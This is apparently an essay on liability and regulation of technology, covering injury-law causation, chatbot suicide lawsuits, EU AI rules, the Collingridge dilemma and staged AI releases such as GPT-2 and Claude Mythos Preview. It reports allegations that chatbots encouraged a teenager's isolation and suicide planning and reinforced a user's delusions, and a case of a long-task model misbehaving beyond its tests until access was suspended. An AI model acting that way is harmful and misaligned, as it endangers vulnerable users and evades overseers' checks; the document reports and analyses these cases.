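In an ordinary American injury case, the victim has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence is statistical, the product must have at least doubled the risk. A product that multiplies a risk by *R* causes (*R* − 1) / *R* of the cases among its users. At the usual dose, Vioxx multiplied the risk of heart trouble by about 1.47, so it caused about 32 per cent of the cases, and a patient relying on that figure alone would lose. At high doses it multiplied the risk by 3.58 and caused 72 per cent of the cases, so such a patient would win.

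Most of the estimated effects of social media are far below this threshold. The study of Facebook's spread across colleges estimated an effect equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent. On that estimate, Facebook caused about 7 per cent of the cases. Among a million students, that is 20,000 more with depression, none of whom could prove from the statistics that Facebook was to blame. A court could instead award every depressed student 7 per cent of their losses. Courts rarely do this, although California's highest court did something similar in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken DES. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market.

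K.G.M.'s lawyers persuaded a jury about one person's history, but New Mexico sued over harm to the whole community, so it did not have to connect Instagram with a particular child's illness. Meta argued that other platforms and hardships such as poverty and violence had also damaged young people's mental health. The judge agreed, but held that a cause "need not be the only explanation" for a harm.

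The court called the harm a "highly probable result of Meta's actions", which is more confident than the research on mental health supports. But the case also concerned sexual exploitation and lost sleep, and the court had evidence that outside researchers lacked. In an internal presentation from 2022, Meta's staff reported that 18.3 per cent of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use over a week. According to an internal document from 2019, teenagers made up 26 per cent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to adults it classed as groomers. Lawsuits can therefore reveal harms as well as make companies pay for them, though this one did so years after Meta's staff had documented them.

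### Claims over AI systems

Section 230 is less likely to protect a chatbot's developer, because the law covers only information provided by someone else and the chatbot composes its own replies. Written conversations also give a jury more direct evidence than a statistical study does, though they do not establish what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of them and died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle this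 case and several others, before any jury had decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They say that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that it had not caused his death, that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, saying that ChatGPT had strengthened the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Adams was not the user in those conversations, so the claim concerns harm to a third party, which economists call an externality.

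Claims like these will be easier to bring in the European Union. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A developer is strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or personal data. The defect may come from an update or from something the system learned after its sale. If technical complexity makes the case excessively hard to prove, and the victim shows that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm, a court can presume that this is true unless the developer proves otherwise. A developer is generally not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter a good deal for AI.

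The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as those of someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, though claimants would still have had to prove fault. In 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

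Some American proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers, and others would make it harder. A Senate bill from 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems under federal law. Another, the RISE Act, would protect developers who publish information about their models from some claims over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. The state also lets people sue companies that break its safety rules for companion chatbots.

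In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override many of them. If such a law also barred injury claims, developers would gain the kind of protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*, but Medtronic's catheter had first gone through full premarket approval. Barring claims without requiring a comparable review would remove liability as a control on AI developers and put nothing in its place.

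None of these laws solves the problem of harm too large for a developer to pay for. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay about 6 per cent of the damage, whereas the company in the earlier example could pay 20 per cent. A large developer can therefore have less reason to be careful than a small company with a less dangerous product. In the worst cases, there might also be no working court to hear the claim.

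## When to write the rules

If a harm would be too large for any company to pay for, the threat of lawsuits is not enough, and governments need rules that take effect before it happens. But legislators can write rules too early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow".

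### Keeping mistakes cheap to correct

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), explain that Collingridge wanted governments and companies to prefer technologies whose faults they could find quickly and correct cheaply. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. His four warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure.

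Suppose an electricity company expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts. It can spend ten years building one large plant, or add 50-megawatt units as demand appears. If demand grows by only 150 megawatts, the company can stop after three small units, whereas a large plant would be mostly idle. A company that had built the large plant might then promote electric heating to use the spare power, which would make its forecast look right. But small units usually cost more per megawatt.

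By this test, a hosted AI model is easy to correct in its first weeks and harder once hospitals and software companies have built their work around it. Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to identify them or how they would gain influence.

### Leaded petrol

The dilemma rests on the premises that nobody can foresee a technology's effects early and that changing it late is very costly. The history of leaded petrol casts some doubt on both.

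In the early 1920s, General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that made engines run better. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes a cluster of poisonings at a New Jersey refinery that killed five workers. In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, reports that use of the additive was nearly universal by 1950.

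Henderson could predict the harm but not prove it, because before the 1940s scientists could not measure lead in small enough quantities to study its effects on the public. The correct warning is also easy to pick out in hindsight. In the 1970s, some biologists feared that genetically altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and cause epidemics, which did not happen. A legislature that received both warnings without knowing the outcomes would have had trouble telling which one to act on.

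Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviews about forty years of such cases in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists can predict much of the pollution from an engine that nobody has built yet. Governments have managed these risks fairly well. They have had more trouble when a product did harm in a newly discovered way, as the gases in refrigerators and spray cans did by destroying the ozone layer. They have also struggled when the harm depends mainly on how people use a technology, or when one name covers many different technologies, as Parson says "AI" does.

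The second premise is also only partly true. From 1975, new American cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins the catalytic converters that cleaned their exhaust. But the Environmental Protection Agency had already proposed limits on lead for health reasons in 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the agency read the law as allowing it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm, but the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would publicly support the proposal. A rapid phase-down of lead followed in 1986.

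An entrenched product can therefore be replaced, especially if a substitute exists and the equipment that uses it wears out anyway. But the delay did enormous damage. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002 and that the last, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning. The programme cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, though city soils still contain the lead.

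Governments can also control a risk they do not fully understand. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success, apart from Chernobyl and the unsolved problem of waste. A few expert operators ran the reactors, and engineers added several layers of protection against failures they could not predict. Similarly, only a few companies train the most capable AI models. However, heavy precaution also causes deaths if it keeps a more harmful technology in use. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010.

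### Promising not to reopen an approval

If a product's effects become clear only in use, a regulator could allow it now and review it later. But the prospect of a later review can stop a firm from launching a useful product, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) show in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*.

In the model, the regulator first permits or blocks the product. If the firm launches it, everyone learns its true effects after the first period, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo the launch at the firm's expense. The regulator gives this order only if the harm still to come exceeds the cost of undoing the launch.

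Suppose a product would stay in use for five years and is equally likely to be good, worth $30 million a year to society, or bad, costing society $10 million a year. Both figures include the firm's profit. The firm earns $1 million a year from a good product, because most of the benefit goes to other people, and $3 million a year from a bad one. After a year, the regulator would order a bad product withdrawn, because undoing the launch costs $20 million and four more years of harm would cost $40 million.

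| Policy | Firm's expected profit from launching ($ million) | Society's expected gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Review after a year | −6 | 0, because the firm does not launch |
| Promise never to reopen the approval | 10 | 50 |
| Review after a year, with $13 million in compensation for a withdrawal | 0.5 | 60 |

If the regulator can reopen the approval, the firm would make $5 million over five years from a good product but lose $17 million on a bad one, so it doesn't launch. A promise never to reopen the approval solves this, but society then has to put up with any bad product for five years. Compensation works better, if the government is willing to pay it. In some cases the regulator could also promise to withdraw only the worst products, but a firm would struggle to check whether the regulator was keeping that promise.

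The promise is useful only if the product is good on average and the threat of review would stop the firm from launching. If the product is bad on average, whether to allow the launch depends on the cost of undoing it. Suppose the chance of a bad product in the example is 80 per cent, and the firm would launch anyway. Society then loses an average of $2 million in the first year, but allowing the launch is still worthwhile if undoing it costs less than $27.5 million, because the regulator keeps the product only if it turns out to be good.

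Firms can deliberately make an approval more expensive to undo. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission allowed Facebook to buy WhatsApp in 2014. When the FTC sued six years later to undo the purchase, Facebook had begun to integrate the two services, making them more expensive to separate. A federal judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025. But the threat of review can improve a firm's behaviour. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook limited message forwarding on WhatsApp partly to win goodwill from governments.

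There is little reason to make such a promise to the leading AI developers, who earn a great deal from their models, are eager to launch, and can withdraw a hosted model fairly cheaply at first. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can undo the release, even after a later review. The model behind such a promise also depends on a year of use revealing everything, but Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before its maker withdrew it.

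### When regulators can act only after launch

Regulators often fall behind because technology changes faster than the law. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog on technology policy, attributes this "pacing problem" partly to people quickly adopting new tools and expecting better ones, and partly to governments becoming worse at adapting.

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies a regulator in this position. A firm divides a fixed budget between making its product work and investigating whether it is harmful. Spending more on safety research makes everyone more likely to learn about the harm, but makes the firm less likely to have a product to sell. After launch, the regulator can fine the firm for a proven harm. If the harm is still unknown, the regulator can investigate, or try to ban the product without proof.

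Ideally, whichever side can investigate more cheaply should do most of the investigating. But Figueroa and colleagues find that the rules that produce the best regulatory decisions after launch also remove the firm's reason to investigate before it. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves an uninvestigated product on sale, so the firm gains nothing by looking for harm and risks a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans an uninvestigated product. The firm could avoid the ban by establishing how harmful the product is, but the fine would then take all its profit. To make the firm investigate, the government has to accept some worse decisions after launch, for example by capping the fine below the level that would be best at that stage.

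Competition makes each firm investigate less, although several firms together may learn more than a monopolist would. The model applies best to products that a firm can't easily modify, such as asbestos, and it assumes that all the firm's findings become public. AI developers can alter their hosted systems and may keep bad results secret. A duty to publish safety tests would bring their situation closer to the model, but would also give them a reason to run fewer tests.

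### Pauses, expiry dates, sandboxes and thresholds

Governments and scientists have tried several ways to gain time or to avoid fixing a rule too early.

**Temporary moratoria.** In July 1974, 11 American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions based on each experiment's risk. The U.S. National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them substantially within three years, as experience reduced the fear of an accident.

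Parson attributes the success to public funding, which gave agencies influence over researchers, and to the small number of scientists involved, who knew one another. He also accepts that the scientists may have been lucky, because they had no reliable way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe when they resumed work.

The seller of leaded petrol also paused sales, in May 1925, while seven scientists investigated, according to a company document published by ToxicDocs, an archive of industry papers. The scientists reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" it if suitable regulations controlled its use, and sales resumed. Eight months was long enough to look for acute poisoning, but not for slow damage to children. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none of the leading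 laboratories did. They lacked the conditions that had helped the biologists, because they relied on private money and competed with one another.

**Sunset clauses.** A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This should force legislators to review the evidence, but they often decide without doing so. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date so that it could reconsider them, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after a study for the Justice Department had concluded that it was still too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime. A sunset clause in an AI law could therefore end a useful rule before anyone had measured its effects.

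**Regulatory sandboxes.** In a sandbox, a regulator lets a few companies test a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Arizona tried something similar by inviting companies to test self-driving cars on its roads with few conditions. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who had never agreed to take part in a test, as she crossed a street. The governor then suspended the company's tests. Sandboxes, like other small trials, also miss harms that appear only in mass use. The EU has nevertheless expanded its use of sandboxes for AI. Its AI Office may now set one up for the whole union, according to netlaw.bg, a Bulgarian legal site.

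**Thresholds.** Legislators can limit a rule to companies or products above a certain size, as Europe does with its strictest duties for platforms. This spares small firms, but it gives a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and unusually many French firms have 49. Legislators can also set the threshold in the wrong place. In 2018, Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed the weaker rules in its own review.

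The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

### Disclosure first, binding rules later

Legislators can also start by requiring companies to publish what they know about a risk, and later use that evidence to write stricter rules. But the stricter rules may take decades to arrive. The United States has required health warnings on cigarette packets since 1966, but Congress did not give the FDA power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

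Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that it is time to take the second step for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws, including one in California and one in New York, that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents.

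Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding weaknesses in software, has changed this. He now wants binding rules, including government power to block dangerous models. He would still postpone the most drastic measures, such as those suited to nuclear materials, until there is more reason to think AI needs them.

Adam Thierer argues for waiting in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He says governments should allow new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm. Officials who guess at future harms may block good products. The European Union's AI Act gives this argument some support. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them later.

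Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Mythos Preview demonstrated a dangerous ability, and Amodei treats that as enough. A stricter critic could wait for actual victims. If the harm is small and reversible, waiting does little damage and produces a better rule. But Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI models went from barely writing usable code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. If legislators wait for victims, the models that caused the harm may be long out of date by the time a law passes.

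His evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. He says the cyber risks are real now, but only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. His proposal covers all of these, so for some of them he too is asking for binding rules before the danger has been demonstrated. He also has a commercial interest in compulsory tests, since a large company can afford them more easily than a small one, although Anthropic would have to pass them as well.

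To reduce the disadvantages of acting early, Parson suggests that legislators give technically expert regulators broad powers, including the power to tighten or loosen rules as evidence arrives. Congress could then settle who has authority before the danger is clear, since that takes a long time, and leave the details for later. The drawback, as Parson acknowledges, is that this moves power from elected politicians to officials.

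### One European law at two speeds

In July 2026, the EU changed its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed some rules and quickly added another.

The delayed rules require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human supervision. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that these duties were delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending. For AI in products such as medical devices, they were delayed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the AI Act.

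The official reason, according to the European Parliament's statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that the technical standards and guidance companies needed were not ready. A company cannot easily comply with a general duty to manage risks if nobody has settled what that means in practice. But the European Commission also presented the proposal as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden. None of these reasons implies that the systems had become less risky.

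The new rule bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Committees of the European Parliament added the ban on "nudification" to the bill on 18 March 2026, according to Greens/EFA (2026), the group that proposed it. The ban took effect on 2 December, less than nine months later.

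A scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made the difference. Euronews reports that Grok had generated millions of sexually explicit images of women and children without consent. A woman who recognises herself in a fake photograph can complain to a newspaper, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the application. The ban also needed no technical standard for managing risk, and few politicians wanted to defend the apps.

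The timetable for the high-risk duties also helped supporters of the ban, who were able to attach it to a bill that was already moving quickly. Some of the duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, so the EU had to pass the postponement before then. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the date the postponement took effect as 27 July, six days before the deadline.

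Even this ban was fast only when measured from the scandal, since an app called DeepNude was already producing fake nude images of women in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies spread. By 2026, according to Euronews, people had downloaded apps for making deepfake pornography more than 705 million times.

Many of these services were already hard to remove when the ban began. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research for Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online that afternoon. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement. The Commission had also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were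 preventing the spread of such tools.

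## How AI developers have staged their own releases

AI developers were deciding who could use a new model, and when, long before the EU's AI rules began to apply. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared they would be used to produce fake news and spam. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 because it feared the model would be used for hacking. When OpenAI delayed GPT-2, nobody knew whether the danger was real. Outside testers had confirmed much of the danger from Mythos Preview, but it was unclear whether delaying its release would make anyone safer.

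### Ways to stage a model

A developer can stage a release by size, publishing a small version of a model before a large one; by audience, starting with a few vetted organisations; or by function, opening the model to everyone but withholding some abilities. OpenAI's first programming interface for GPT-3, for example, only let users query the model. A developer can later add functions such as fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a customer's own data.

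How much of a release a developer can undo depends mainly on where the model runs. With a hosted model, the developer can quickly tighten the safeguards or cut off a customer. Publishing the weights is irreversible and lets users remove the content filters. Vetting the people who download the weights helps only a little, because an approved researcher can pass them to someone else.

Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release, set out six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

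| Level | Example | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything, since outsiders have nothing |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | Only the versions it has not yet published |
| Hosted | Midjourney's image generator | Access, for any user at any time |
| Programming interface | GPT-3 | Access, though other companies may have built products on it |
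| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Nothing |
| Fully open, with training data and code | BLOOM | Nothing |

Unlike the other release categories, which describe a level of access, "staged" describes how access changes over time. Access to GPT-2 was heavily restricted at first, but anyone can download it today.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, which was new in 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* why OpenAI did not publish all four sizes of the model at once. The company worried people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It planned to study each size before publishing the next, and hoped other researchers and the public would use the time to adapt.

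Researchers at Cornell University tested how convincing the models were. They had three of the models continue a real New York Times article, picked the most readable results and asked people to judge them.

| Published in 2019 | Parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) | How often readers found its fake news credible |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | About 66 per cent |
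| August | 774 million | About 75 per cent |
| November | 1.5 billion | About 75 per cent |

Real articles scored about the same as those written by the two larger models. In a follow-up that did not use hand-picked articles, going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made less difference than the previous increase in size. A staged release ought to produce this kind of evidence, because it suggested that publishing the largest model would add little to the danger from the models already released.

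OpenAI built a promising detector, which recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95 per cent accuracy in a test where half the texts were written by people. Where machine-written text is rare, however, most of the posts such a detector flags could be human. If a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time about both kinds, it flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts were written by people. Some detectors also did little better than guessing when the text was generated with a different method of picking words from the one used in training. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on writing from different extremist ideologies and found that it soon produced text consistent with each one. An existing detector missed most of this text.

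OpenAI also watched public forums for misuse. It found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear sign that anyone had carried them out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could not reveal what skilled criminals or governments were doing, and they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

Meanwhile, outsiders caught up with OpenAI. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that they could. OpenAI released its own largest version more than two months later, so the last part of its delay cannot have given much protection.

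### Was the caution needless?

Many academics thought at the time that OpenAI was being too cautious with GPT-2, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI later moved towards their view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". The document explained that OpenAI had expected AI to become powerful in one sudden jump, in which case the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous.

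Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that OpenAI had released the model "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step", and that nobody had based the decision on a sudden jump. He thought the new account created a burden of proof that would let a company keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

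The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the history. Solaiman and colleagues give the risk of misuse and the need for testing and time to adapt as the reasons for staging, much the same reasons OpenAI now gives for releasing models step by step.

GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous, since no harm was visible even after anyone could download the full model in November 2019. There is also no good evidence that the delay prevented any harm. But OpenAI could not have known this in February, and a sensible precaution against an unlikely danger will usually look needless afterward. The nine-month delay was also a minor inconvenience, because the full model was only a somewhat better version of a text generator with few serious uses. OpenAI's decision was reasonable given what it knew, but GPT-2 is nearly useless as a test of whether staging works, because there was so little harm to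 prevent.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI calls its current approach "iterative deployment". The company releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer, because laboratory tests cannot cover everything that millions of people will try. Gradual releases also let schools, employers and legislators adjust to modest changes as they come rather than to a huge one later. On this view, both the developer and the public learn less about models that are kept secret until they are very powerful.

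The approach depends on steps small enough that experience with one model is a guide to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that it works best when a company makes frequent releases with minor changes, but he doubted that all of OpenAI's changes would be minor. Mythos Preview was not a minor change; Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combines about 15 tests of hacking ability, puts it around seven months ahead of the previous trend.

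Staged release also works only if harms appear before the next model does. Spam is visible within days, but economists needed years of surveys to estimate Facebook's effects on students. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites results implying that AI's abilities on software tasks double about every 4.2 months. At that rate, if a harm takes a year to notice, models will have improved about sevenfold on that measure by then. TheZvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a developer who responds only to effects it can already see will therefore always respond too late.

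Finally, the developer must be willing to stop. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI did. While a few of its staff were using a model trained for very long tasks, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that small deployments reveal problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence of willingness to stop, because OpenAI did not risk disappointing paying customers or losing them to a rival.

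Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, objects that the public never agreed to be part of the experiment. This objection is hard to answer when a product harms people who don't use it. Restricting the early stages to volunteers or vetted organisations reduces the problem, although what developers learn from these users may not apply to everyone else.

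### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find serious software flaws and write code to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Mythos had found bugs in every major operating system. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic's Logan Graham expected Mythos to find tens of thousands.

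Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar tool. eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* reports that several US government departments also had access, including the National Security Agency, and that at least one unauthorised group reportedly gained access. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

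The early results were impressive for finding flaws but much less so for fixing them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and the numbers shrank at every step:

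- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Human experts had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.
- Anthropic had told the maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws.
- The maintainers had fixed 75.

Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company pointed out that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained and that it expected many more fixes soon.

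They had not appeared in Anthropic's public records by autumn. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic had marked only 217 of 37,966 reported findings as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities.

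The count by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, understates the repairs. Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws by May than the total of 217, so the count evidently leaves out much of what companies repaired in their own code. Even so, 15 fixes in two months is very low for a project meant to get flaws repaired.

Some critics doubted the whole project. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic would not publish the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That is true, but the secrecy also makes the company hard to contradict. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's "early playbook" with GPT-2. The publicity was similar, but the evidence was much stronger this time because Mozilla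 and AISI had seen firsthand what the model could do. Simon Willison, a software developer who does not work for Anthropic, thought the restriction was necessary.

### How long the lead lasted

By one measure, Anthropic's lead lasted about three weeks. AISI tests models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten attempts per model are far too few to distinguish the two results. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was already on general release.

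AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second, harder network. Anthropic may therefore have kept some lead, although neither network had anyone defending it.

Defenders need to know when attackers will be able to use such a model, which may be some time after a rival company builds one. OpenAI's safeguards probably stopped some people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking, but Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

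Defenders would permanently lose their head start once open-weight models caught up. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* cites an estimate that open models trail the best ones by six to nine months, but says that test scores may overstate open models' abilities. On that estimate, attackers would get an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. Defenders would have had a head start of between three weeks and nine months, depending on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

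### What defenders can do with a delay

For a single flaw, Commey's condition for a real head start can be written as

time to find + check + repair + install the repair < time until attackers have an equivalent model.

Mythos Preview greatly shortened the time to find a flaw. It did much less to speed up the other steps, which depend on people who understand the program and users who install updates. If defenders learn of 10,000 serious flaws in the first month and can repair 500 a month, they will have repaired 15 per cent after three months. A second team of programmers would double the number repaired, but a model that finds twice as many flaws would not change it.

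Fixing a given percentage of flaws also reduces the risk by less than that percentage, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has five serious flaws and each has a 15 per cent chance of having been repaired, the chance that all five are gone is less than 1 in 10,000. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 59 per cent. Defenders therefore gain more by thoroughly repairing a few vital programs than by fixing a few flaws in each of a thousand.

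Glasswing seems to have met the condition for companies with their own programmers, such as Mozilla, but mostly not for volunteer projects. Anthropic's own figures fit this pattern. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they could repair their own code without persuading anyone else to do it. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

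VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. As with GPT-2, the limited evidence of harm is not enough to determine whether the repairs came in time, the flaws were never very useful to attackers, or some attacks have gone unnoticed.

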